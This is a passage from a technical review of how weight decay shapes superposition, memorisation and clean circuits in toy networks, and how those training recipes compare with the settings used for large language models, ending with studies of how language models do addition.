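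The network could also give two features a dimension each and ignore the third, or give one feature its own dimension and put the other two at opposite ends of the second dimension. Two features at opposite ends, called an antipodal pair, cancel if both are present. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always has strength 1 when present.

| Arrangement | Sum of squared weights | Average squared error | p = 0.05 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 |
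|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third feature ignored | 2 | p | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| One antipodal pair | 3 | 2p² | 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Triangle | 3 | 1.5p² + 1.5p³ | 0.004 | 0.34 | 1.25 |

Of these three, the triangle is best for p below 1/3, the antipodal pair between 1/3 and 1/2, and ignoring a feature above 1/2. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained followed the same trend. They stored only the most important features, at right angles, when features were common, and stored more when features were rare. Five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions.

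A similar calculation shows what weight decay should do. Take a single feature whose vector has squared length c, and ignore interference. The feature comes out at c times its strength, so its average error is p(1 − c)², and the squared penalty on its vector is (λ/2)c. The total is smallest at

c = 1 − λ/(4p)

or at c = 0 if this is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature that is present 40% of the time keeps a squared length of 0.875, and one that is present 5% of the time or less disappears. The signal passes through the vector twice, on the way in and on the way out, so this is another two-layer path on which the squared penalty removes weak contributions entirely. Interference reduces the benefit of storing a feature, so features that have to share directions should disappear first.

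### From negative to strong weight decay

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied weight decay in networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. Feature *i* appeared with probability proportional to 1/*i*ᵃ, where *a* ranged from 0 (all features equally common) to 2 (a few features dominate). Each input contained one feature on average. Each network trained for 20,000 updates on fresh data, so it had no fixed training set to memorise.

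The values of λ ranged from −1 to 1. Ordinary weight decay with a negative λ would make the weights grow without limit, so the researchers used a different rule for negative values:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηλWᵢ, if λ ≥ 0

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηλWᵢ(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1), if λ < 0

With λ = −1, the second rule moves every vector towards length 1, so no feature can easily disappear. For example, it lengthens a vector of length 0.5 by 0.5η and shortens one of length 1.5 by the same amount.

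With positive λ, the trained vectors had lengths close to either 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than ½, and measured the share of represented features:

φ = (number of features with ‖Wᵢ‖ > ½) / n

In a network with 39 dimensions, one feature per dimension would give φ = 0.039. Strong decay brought φ close to this level. The networks kept roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, and dropped the others. Towards the negative end of the decay range, φ approached 1 for every value of a, so the networks represented nearly all 1,000 features.

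The ten evenly spaced values of λ did not include 0. In larger networks with 10,240 features, λ = 0.1 was enough to bring the number of represented features close to the number of dimensions. The experiment mostly compares shrinking vectors with growing them, so it is weaker evidence about what happens without any decay.

Networks most cleanly kept the most frequent features at right angles and dropped the rest when weight decay (λ) was near 0.5 and the features were unevenly distributed (a above 1). Weaker decay left some overlap between features, while stronger decay removed features that the networks still had room for.

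The formula for c predicts this pattern but not its scale. For a = 1, plain gradient descent with λ = 0.5 would leave only the most frequent feature. The experiments used AdamW, under which rare features can survive much stronger decay.

### The cost of a tidy representation

Among networks of the same width, those with less superposition had a higher loss. If a network stores some features perfectly and drops the rest, each dropped feature adds its mean squared strength, here 4/3, whenever it is present:

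L = (4/3) · Σ pᵢ, summed over the dropped features

For a = 1, the 39 most frequent features account for 57% of all occurrences, so a network that stored only those would have a loss of 0.58. The measured losses of the tidy networks were close to the values calculated this way.

When a network stores everything, its loss comes from overlaps instead. If ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of size

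√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. That is about 1/√m when ν is large, and 0.157 for 1,000 vectors in 39 dimensions. Since the loss depends on the squares of these overlaps, doubling the width should roughly halve it. Liu and colleagues found this scaling for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the tidy networks, extra width helped less. With a = 1.5 and very many features, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 29%.

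Strong decay therefore makes these networks easier to interpret, but partly because they represent less. In modular addition, by contrast, the cleanup removed memorised answers and left everything the task required.

Liu and colleagues then looked for superposition in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with 70 million to 72 billion weights. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature, and used the matrix that turns the final activations into logits as W. These models have many more tokens than dimensions, yet every token had a vector of clearly non-zero length. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, although the measurements were noisy. The researchers conclude that all four families show strong superposition.

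This is good evidence about the output vocabulary but weaker evidence about the concepts inside the models. A token whose vector had length zero would always get a logit of 0, and the model can lower that logit only by giving the token a non-zero vector. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this is one reason language models show strong superposition without negative weight decay. Language models also typically use the λ of 0.1 that nearly eliminated superposition in the larger toy networks, so the toy model's thresholds don't carry over to them.

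### Two features on one neuron, with neurons to spare

In the toy model, features overlap because there are too few dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed that two features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Their version of the toy model has no biases and at least as many neurons, m, as features, n. Each training input contains exactly one feature. An ℓ1 penalty of strength μ on the activations pushes each feature to use few neurons.

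Let w be the size of the weight between one feature and one neuron. Leaving out interference and constant factors, it changes as

dw/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) · w − μ

Growth is proportional to the weight, but the penalty subtracts the same amount, μ, from every weight. Weights above μ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the feature's weight vector approaches length 1, until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one that started with the largest weight. Weight decay would subtract λw instead of μ, which shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same proportion without favouring the largest.

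Two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1) / (2m)

In half of the collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one of them stops being represented by that neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite. When one feature is present, the output for the other is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so nothing in training separates the two. For 256 features, this predicts about 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and about 4 in one with 4,096. Experimental results over this range roughly matched the prediction.

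A commenter in the forum discussion objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. If both were present, their opposite weights would cancel, as in an antipodal pair, and the network would get both wrong. They predicted that shared neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features often occurred together and training lasted long enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that an experiment should vary how often they do. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), a later version of the work, gives noise in the neurons as another cause of sharing.

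Settings other than weight decay, such as the learning rate, can make neurons less polysemantic. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly projected 512 features into 64 dimensions and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses to the individual features. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of all features.

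The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably stop weak interference from other features from activating them. Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the biases near −1, so low that no neuron was active and the gradient was zero. Then they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved them towards zero until neurons became active and ordinary learning began. They switched the decay off for the second half of training.

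With this method, 30 to 50% of the neurons became monosemantic as long as the starting bias was below about −√p, where p is the probability that a feature is present (−0.125 for p = 1/64). The loss was about the same as without the method. An ℓ1 penalty on the activations worked about as well when its strength was right, although such a penalty produced shared neurons in the experiment by Lecomte and colleagues.

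Decay matters here mainly because of its timing. Slower decay gave more monosemantic neurons on a harder task, which required absolute values, and also helped when features were very rare. In both cases, fast decay seems to remove the negative bias before the network learns the features. Hobbhahn likewise found, in *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, that results from the original toy model change considerably if the biases do not start at zero.

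### Storing examples instead of features

These experiments all used fresh data at every step. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the toy model on fixed datasets. The data had 10,000 features, each present in one input in a thousand, and the model had only two dimensions to represent them. Each input contained about ten features, and two inputs rarely shared any.

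With few training examples, the feature vectors formed a messy scatter, but the activations for the T training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition. As with modular multiplication, the mechanism looks diffuse when described in terms of features but simple in terms of examples. With a large dataset, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the others.

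Memorising in this way requires long vectors. When T examples form a polygon of radius r, each example's dot product is r² with itself and r²cos(360°/T) with its neighbour. The biases have to cancel the second value, which leaves a signal proportional to r²(1 − cos(360°/T)) if all features have equal strength. For that factor to equal 1, r² must be about 1.4 with 5 examples and 46 with 30.

In an extension published with Henighan and colleagues' paper, Jermyn varied the weight decay strength λ and found that it did not change the dataset size at which networks switched from storing examples to storing features. This contradicted the hypothesis that weight decay determines when the switch happens. The networks switched when each feature had appeared in about ten examples. λ also had no effect on the critical dataset size in most of the ungrokking experiments.

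Weight decay did affect how well the networks performed around the switch. At λ = 0.01, test loss rose and then fell as the dataset grew. In networks with four dimensions, λ = 1 removed this bump. The runs had 50,000 updates and a learning rate that peaked at 0.001, so they lasted only about a quarter of a decay time at λ = 0.01, compared with 25 decay times at λ = 1.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* later corrected part of this account. Between about 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the original networks had fitted neither description because they were poorly trained. After trying many learning rates, the researchers found that memorising gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when each feature has appeared about 500 times. Over much of that range, the best-trained networks stored clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. The original networks had therefore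 learned features at dataset sizes where memorising would have given a lower training loss.

Repetition can cause memorisation even in a large dataset. In another of Jermyn's runs, one example that appeared five times among 30,000 took the place of one of the five features.

### When weight decay increases the overlap

The features in these toy models are independent, but many features in real data occur together. Suppose two features always occur together. If their vectors are at right angles, each needs a length of 1, so the sum of squares is 2. If the vectors share a direction, each needs a squared length of only ½, because each feature's output also includes the other's signal and ½ + ½ = 1. This halves the sum of squares to 1, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Weight decay therefore favours merging the features. If one of them later occurs alone, the network outputs both at half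 strength.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports this effect in networks that compress text data. With weight decay or a very narrow layer, words with related meanings formed clusters. Using the ReLU to filter out interference would have required a vector of about length 1 for every feature, while exploiting the correlations between features required much smaller weights.

Weight decay can have a similar effect without a narrow layer. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), image classifiers trained with stronger decay had representations with fewer effective dimensions and more interference between features. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned several tasks at once needed about 6.3 directions with weight decay λ = 0.3, but about 4.3 with λ ≥ 0.5. The paper interprets this as tighter packing,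 although the number of directions does not measure how much the features overlap.

Dropout can also reduce how much a network represents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that increasing dropout steadily lowered both the number of effective features and the accuracy. But in Nanda and colleagues' networks, dropout increased the number of frequencies. Both results could occur because dropout encourages redundant copies, which take up room that other features could have used.

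Whether weight decay untangles features depends on the features. If they are independent and outnumber the dimensions, moderate decay reduces overlap by deleting the rarer ones, and stronger decay also deletes some that would have fitted. If they usually occur together, decay tends to merge them. If there is room for all of them and two still share a neuron, the squared penalty does little to separate them, and the initial biases and the learning rate matter more. For a language model, deletion is the most worrying of these effects. A rare but real feature and a leftover piece of a memorising circuit both lower the average training loss only slightly, so decay strong enough to remove the leftover piece may well remove the feature too.

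## How far is the toy recipe from the way large language models are trained?

Nanda and colleagues trained their toy transformer with weight decay λ = 1, ten times the 0.1 that *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) calls standard practice for language models. Comparing λ alone can mislead, because each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, and runs differ in their learning rate η and length. The right λ also depends on the width of the network. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares two common schemes for scaling networks up. In both, the learning rate of the hidden layers falls as width grows and λ rises by the same factor, so ηλ stays the same.

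OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these settings for their leading models, so the comparison has to rely on developers who release their weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, gives an unusually full account of its model's settings. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a small part of the network.

| Setting | Toy transformer | Beam |
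|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 227,000 | 501 billion, of which 23 billion are active for each token |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamC, a variant of AdamW |
| Strength of weight decay, λ | 1 | about 0.24 at the peak |
| Learning rate | 0.001 throughout | 0.00076 at the peak, falling to a thousandth of that |
| Shrinkage per update, ηλ | 0.1% | 0.018% at the peak |
| Batch | all 3,830 training pairs | about 50 million tokens |
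| Updates | 40,000 | about 473,000 |
| Distinct training data | 3,830 pairs | 13.7 trillion tokens |
| Passes over the data | 40,000 | 1.7 on average |
| Initialisation | default scale | default scale (standard deviation falls with the square root of a layer's inputs) |
| Normalisation layers | none | before and after every attention and neuron layer |

Beam's developers set the shrinkage per update directly. Dividing it by the learning rate gives a λ of 0.24, which is comparable with λ values in PyTorch's convention.

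### Total decay over a whole run

The toy run lasts 40 decay times. Language-model developers lower the learning rate during training, and the decay weakens with it, so the length of their runs in decay times is the sum of ηλ over all the updates. Beam's decay follows the square of its learning-rate schedule, which is a cosine curve from the peak to almost zero. The square of that curve averages 3/8, so Beam's 473,000 updates contribute about as much decay as 177,000 updates at the peak would. (The number of updates assumes that the batch size stayed constant.)

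*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a training run with the usual λ of 0.1, on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million. The learning rate was 0.00026 for the first 28 trillion tokens, fell to a tenth of that over the next 12 trillion and then stayed there. The optimiser was Muon, which computes the learning step differently from AdamW but can shrink the weights in the same way.

| Run | Peak ηλ | Updates | Equivalent updates at the peak | Decay times |
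|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | 0.001 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40 |
| Beam | 0.00018 | 473,000 | 177,000 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.000026 | 447,000 | 348,000 | 9 |

Beam goes through nearly as much decay as the toy transformer, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes through about a quarter as much. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained on 33 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, which comes to about seven decay times if its λ was also 0.1. Nine decay times are enough to shrink a starting weight to about 0.01% of its size, so in these models too, the learning step has rebuilt almost everything in the final weights.

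Bergsma and colleagues used hundreds of training runs to find out how much decay gives the lowest loss. They treat the weights as a running average of past learning steps, in which a step counts for less by a factor of e after each decay time. They then measure the decay time as a share of the run:

τ = 1 / (ηλ × number of updates)

If τ is 0.2, the final weights mostly reflect the last fifth of training. The best τ fell as the number of training tokens per weight increased, roughly in proportion to (tokens per weight)^−0.52. It was around 1 at one token per weight. Bergsma and colleagues give 0.01 for 1,000 tokens per weight, but their exponent implies about 0.03.

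Inverting τ gives the best number of decay times at the peak learning rate, which is about 5 for 20 tokens per weight (a common choice when computing power is the limit) and about 36 for 1,000. Their learning rate fell linearly to zero, which roughly halves the actual totals. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on 5.9 and 5.5 trillion tokens respectively. The same law suggests about 17 and 7 decay times for these models, after halving. Beam's 32 is higher than the law suggests, whether we count only its active weights (18) or all of them (4), but the law comes from models without experts.

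The toy run has 0.017 distinct training pairs per weight, for which the law gives roughly a tenth of a decay time. Counting every repetition raises this to 675 pairs per weight, for which the law gives roughly 30 decay times. The law was fitted to text, so it is only weak evidence about modular addition, but it suggests that forty decay times is ordinary for the number of examples the run processes, though extremely long for the number of distinct examples.

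Different values of λ can give almost the same loss. In one of Bergsma's comparisons, a model with 111 million weights had a loss of 2.810 with the default settings and 2.805 with the best λ. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the λ with the lowest pretraining loss can be 0.1 or higher, depending on the training regime.

### Repeated data and fresh data

The much larger difference is in how often the data is repeated. The toy transformer trains on each pair 40,000 times, while Beam trains on its text 1.7 times on average. Within one decay time, the toy transformer goes through its whole training set 1,000 times. At the peak, one of Beam's decay times covers about 280 billion tokens, or 2% of its distinct text.

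In the toy run, every update includes every pair, which keeps the memorising circuit useful until a more efficient one replaces it. When a document appears only once or twice in training, later updates don't rebuild what the model memorised about that document alone, so weight decay can erase it even if no more efficient circuit replaces it.

The erasing is uneven, however, because Beam's decay fades along with its learning rate. The last 41% of training spans only one decay time, so whatever the model stores from those nearly ten trillion tokens is still mostly there at the end. The toy transformer trains at full decay until it stops, and its last decay time covers only the final 2.5% of the run.

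More of Beam's training text was repeated than the average number of passes suggests. Its developers trained it on the code 2.3 times and on the scientific and mathematical text 2.1 times, but used only part of the multilingual text. At least 44% of the training tokens were therefore repeats, though two or so passes is still far fewer than 40,000.

The toy transformer also fits its training pairs within the first 1,400 epochs, so more than 96% of the run comes afterwards. The theories of grokking by Musat and by Varma and colleagues apply to this later period. A language model never reaches such a period in a single pass over a large corpus, because the next word is often unpredictable. The training loss therefore stays well above zero, and its gradient continues to compete with weight decay.

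Nanda's small transformers also formed circuits when trained on fresh data, with no delay before they generalised. The lack of a delay in language-model training is therefore weak evidence about whether a generalising circuit has formed.

### What weight decay does to normalised layers

Beam uses RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by their root-mean-square size. Doubling all the weights in a matrix doubles its output, but an RMSNorm directly after the matrix cancels the doubling. The overall scale of such a matrix therefore doesn't affect what the network computes, so a penalty on that scale does not directly penalise complexity.

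Weight decay still matters because it affects the size of the weights, which determines how far each update turns them. A sideways step of length 0.02 turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 1.1 degrees, but a vector of length 2 by only half as much.

The appendices of the *Beam Model Technical Report* derive the size at which the weights settle. Rescaling the matrix leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the weights. The learning step is then roughly at right angles to them, although Adam's rescaling and momentum can tilt it. If the weights have length w and the step has length ηu, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length after one update:

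w² ← (1 − ηλ)² w² + η²u²

Decay removes about 2ηλw² and the step adds η²u². The two balance when

ηu / w = √(2ηλ)

The left-hand side is the effective step size, the length of the step relative to the weights. Beam's peaks at √(2 × 0.00018), or 1.9%. Doubling the weight decay would raise it to 2.7%. In normalised layers, stronger weight decay therefore acts like a higher learning rate.

Without weight decay, every sideways step would make the weights a little longer, so the effective learning rate would fall even with a fixed step size. Starting from length 1 with steps of 0.02, the weights would reach length 2.24 after 10,000 updates, and each step would have gone from 2% of their length to 0.9%.

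Beam's developers used this result to tune their settings. They first varied the effective step size and found a clear best value. Then they kept the decay fixed and varied the peak learning rate over a nearly threefold range. According to the formula, this changes only the size of the weights. The validation loss was generally flat, so they concluded that the second search was unnecessary. In the networks of Truong and colleagues, by contrast, the time to generalise grew exponentially with the weight norm.

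Normalisation also undermines the argument that weight decay favours sparse circuits on the grounds that a computation through several layers incurs the smallest penalty when it uses few paths. RMSNorm multiplies each of its outputs by an adjustable number called a gain, and Beam's developers exempted the gains from weight decay. A signal that passes through a gain can therefore grow without increasing the penalty. Concentrating a computation on a few paths may still help, since when one part of a normalised matrix contributes a larger share of the output, the other parts contribute less. But this trade-off comes from the normalisation and exists at any λ.

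This applies to only part of the network. The matrix that produces the logits has no normalisation after it, so decay still restrains it directly. In the many transformers that normalise only the input to each layer, the size of a single matrix also matters, because the network adds each layer's output to those of other layers before normalising the sum. Even in a fully normalised matrix, decay erases whatever the learning steps do not rebuild, over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). This may be why the small transformers of Pracher and colleagues had much the same pattern of timing as simpler networks, despite their LayerNorm.

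For the same reason, the initialisation scale matters somewhat less. Making the starting weights of a normalised matrix ten times larger means the first updates turn it only a tenth as far, which resembles lazy training. Decay at Beam's peak rate would undo this in 2.3 decay times, or less than 3% of the run. Language-model developers don't normally enlarge the weights anyway. Beam's standard deviation for a layer with 5,120 inputs is about 0.014, and *DepthBench* (2026) uses another common default, 0.02 for every layer. Kalra and Barkeshli add that gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training makes the difference in initialisation between their two schemes negligible. These recipes therefore have no close counterpart to the large starting weights that produced grokking on images and film reviews.

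### When data run short

If repetition makes strong weight decay useful, language models should need stronger decay when their data repeat. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this by restricting models to 200 million tokens of web text and placing no limit on computing power. With the usual λ of 0.1, adding passes or weights eventually raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size. The best λ was between 0.8 and 3.2, and every larger model now did better than the smaller ones.

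Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of repetition with hundreds of models of up to a billion weights. They first predicted each model's loss as if all its tokens were new. In the simplest version of their law, repetition then adds

P · R · N / U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of weights and U the number of distinct tokens. P is a fitted constant that depends on λ. Doubling the model or halving the text doubles the added loss. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced P by about 70%.

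R · N / U gives a rough idea of how strongly a training run encourages memorising. The table lists its value for the toy transformer, Kim's four best settings and Beam. For the toy transformer, U is the number of training pairs.

| Run | Passes | Weights per distinct example | R · N / U | λ | Peak ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | 40,000 | 59 | 2,400,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 150 million weights, 200 million tokens | 16 | 0.75 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.0024 |
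| 300 million weights, 200 million tokens | 16 | 1.5 | 23 | 1.6 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million weights, 200 million tokens | 8 | 3 | 21 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion weights, 200 million tokens | 8 | 7 | 49 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |
| Beam | 1.7 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.00018 |

The toy transformer's value is far outside the range in which Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law, so it cannot be used to predict a loss. But its order of magnitude shows how unusual the toy data are. The toy model's weight decay is not unusually strong compared with that of Kim's four models, which all shrink their weights faster per update.

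Strong decay is harmful when no data is repeated. In Lovelace's single-pass runs, λ = 1 gave a higher loss than λ = 0.1 at every amount of computing power. With 250 million distinct tokens, the two settings performed about equally at roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, where two models with 350 million weights, each trained for six passes, had perplexities of 23.4 (λ = 0.1) and 22.9 (λ = 1). Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. With about three times the computing power, the best designs according to the law reached 23.1 (λ = 0.1) and 20.3 (λ = 1). These two designs also differed in size and number of passes, so λ alone doesn't account for the whole gap.

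λ is not the only defence against memorising. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, repeated a billion tokens and tuned the batch size as well. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, batches of 64 text sequences gave a loss of 2.98 after 20 passes, while batches of 512 got no lower than 3.12 and were at their best after 8 passes. Small batches make the gradient noisier, which probably makes it harder to fit individual examples. At a batch size of 64, the best λ was 0.3 from the first pass to the last, whereas tuning λ mattered more for large batches and scarcer data.

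The order of the data and the way it was cut into sequences also affected the loss. Kim and colleagues repeated the same batches in the same order in every pass. When Min did this with batches of 512, the best loss was 3.21. Shuffling the sequences lowered it to 3.12, and cutting the documents into new sequences for each pass lowered it to 3.06. The toy recipe has neither source of variation, since every update uses the same complete training set. Weight decay is therefore nearly the only thing discouraging memorisation, which makes the toy transformer more dependent on λ than a language model trained on repeated text in small, varied batches.

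Min also found that applying weight decay to the embeddings, which the original set-up exempted, lowered the loss from 2.97 to 2.95 and moved the best stopping point from 24 to 32 passes. In the toy transformer, decay on the shared embedding may limit the number of frequencies, so exempting the embeddings could change a circuit even where it barely changes the loss.

Developers of large models have little reason to repeat data nearly as much as the toy recipe does. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that repeated tokens become less valuable as models grow and as the number of distinct tokens per weight rises. Extrapolating from models of up to 600 million weights, they recommend about four passes through the data for a model with 3 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, and fewer for larger models or more plentiful text. But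 Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. If that continues, more developers will have to repeat their data, and the best λ for their models may move closer to the toy value.

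## Do ordinarily trained language models contain circuits as clean?

Addition is the closest comparison, because researchers have reverse-engineered it both in toy transformers and in language models trained on ordinary text. The toy transformers add modulo a fixed number, but a language model completing "15 + 93 =" has to produce 108, so it must compute the size of the answer as well as its position on a circle.

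### Waves in ordinary addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260. Each number was a single token. The model answered 99.7% of the held-out sums correctly.

The researchers then calculated how much each layer added to the logit of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, some layers raised all the numbers near 108, while others raised all the even numbers or all the numbers ending in 8. A Fourier transform showed the repeating patterns as a few strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Long waves are too flat at the top to separate 108 from 107. Short waves separate those two easily but have about the same height at 108 and 98. The sum of the five strongest waves was enough to single out 108.

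To find out whether the model depends on both, Zhou and colleagues removed either all waves longer than about ten numbers or all shorter ones, and measured accuracy on the whole test set:

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons (MLP layers) | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still ended in the right digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. Because every wave counts as either long or short, the experiment shows how the MLP and attention layers divide the computation, but not that a few waves account for nearly all of it. Deletions in Nanda's toy transformer did show this for that model.

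Some commercial models, which the researchers could only query, made similar mistakes. Whenever GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 got a sum wrong, the error was a multiple of 10. This is consistent with computing the last digit from short waves, but carrying errors would produce the same pattern.

### One helix or thousands of rules?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any extra training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models solved between 77% and 98%. They described the activations h for a number a with nine functions:

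h(a) = C · [ a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

C is a fitted matrix. The waves go around circles while the first term keeps rising, so together they trace a kind of helix.

The researchers used patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit doesn't prove that it does. They ran GPT-J on a different sum, overwrote its activations for the first number with the fitted helix for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activations and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix.

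In GPT-J, a few attention heads in the middle layers copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the one in Nanda's networks. However, they could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines, and a Pizza-like computation could also end in a helix for a + b. They acknowledge that GPT-J may use other methods too. For integer division, for multiplying by 1.5 and for a simple equation, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activations that used the same number of dimensions.

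Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion from overlapping evidence. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, on all four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, the attention heads and MLP layers they identified as the arithmetic circuit accounted for 96% of performance, which shows where the computation happens but doesn't explain how it works.

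To explain how the models do arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues looked at the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. Many followed simple rules. For example, when the model computes 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of answers in that range. Other rules concern a single number, such as whether it is even. No rule is sufficient alone, but together they favour 158. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics and conclude that the models neither run a robust algorithm nor memorise sums.

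They also switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. It didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer and some neurons didn't respond to every sum their rule covered.

| Description | What it covers | How well it does |
|---|---|---|
| Five cosines, toy transformer | the logits | 95% of the variance, and deleting the rest lowers the loss |
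| Helix, GPT-J | activations for one number | 86% of the effect of the real activations |
| Sums of waves, GPT-J | inputs to 4,587 neurons | about 75% of the accuracy obtained with the real values |
| Heuristics, Llama3-8B | 3,200 neurons for each operation | 91% match at least one rule |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the descriptions. The third row also starts from a reduced version of GPT-J, which keeps only those 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and solves 80% of the sums the full model can solve. If the waves reproduce 75% of that, they account for about 60% of the full model's correct sums. They also need 27 fitted numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 in all. In the last row, a neuron counts as matching a rule if the overlap between the sums that activate it and the sums the rule predicts is above 0.6, so the match can be loose.

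The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The response of a neuron that fires for every result ending in 8 is a sum of waves with short periods, and that of a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 consists mostly of waves with long periods, so the same neuron could support either account. The accounts differ on whether the neurons carry out a single method. The helix is a short description of how GPT-J represents numbers, but nobody has an equally short description of how its neurons combine them. By that standard, the circuit is much less clean than the one in the toy transformer.

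Language models may not use the algorithm that toy models learn, even where it would suit the task. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, although a circular representation with the same period as the concept would give the answer directly.

### When waves in the embeddings are useless

In toy networks, the random starting weights determine which frequencies appear, but language models all seem to have the same ones, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found these periods in every model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

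They also proved that such waves need not carry usable information. For a small example, place each number from 0 to 99 on a line at the position

last digit + B × first digit

With B = 0, all numbers ending in 8 are at the same point, so the last digit is easy to read off. With B = 1, 29 and 38 are both at 11, so the last digit can no longer be recovered from the position. Yet the Fourier transform has exactly the same strength at period 10 in both cases, because the average positions of the numbers ending in each digit are still evenly spaced.

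A network's number embeddings can contain a strong wave at period 10 without letting a linear classifier read the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several networks, each with 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained a linear classifier to read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer and about 0 for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10.

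They name Nanda's paper among those that inferred modular structure from a Fourier plot. The objection matters little for that paper, because Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies and measured how much worse the network performed. It is more serious for results that rely only on a plot, such as the sparse output weights of the MLP trained with StableMax.

The training data strongly affect whether the classifier works. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the waves in a transformer's embeddings remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Allowing only one or two numbers in each sequence also weakened the result.

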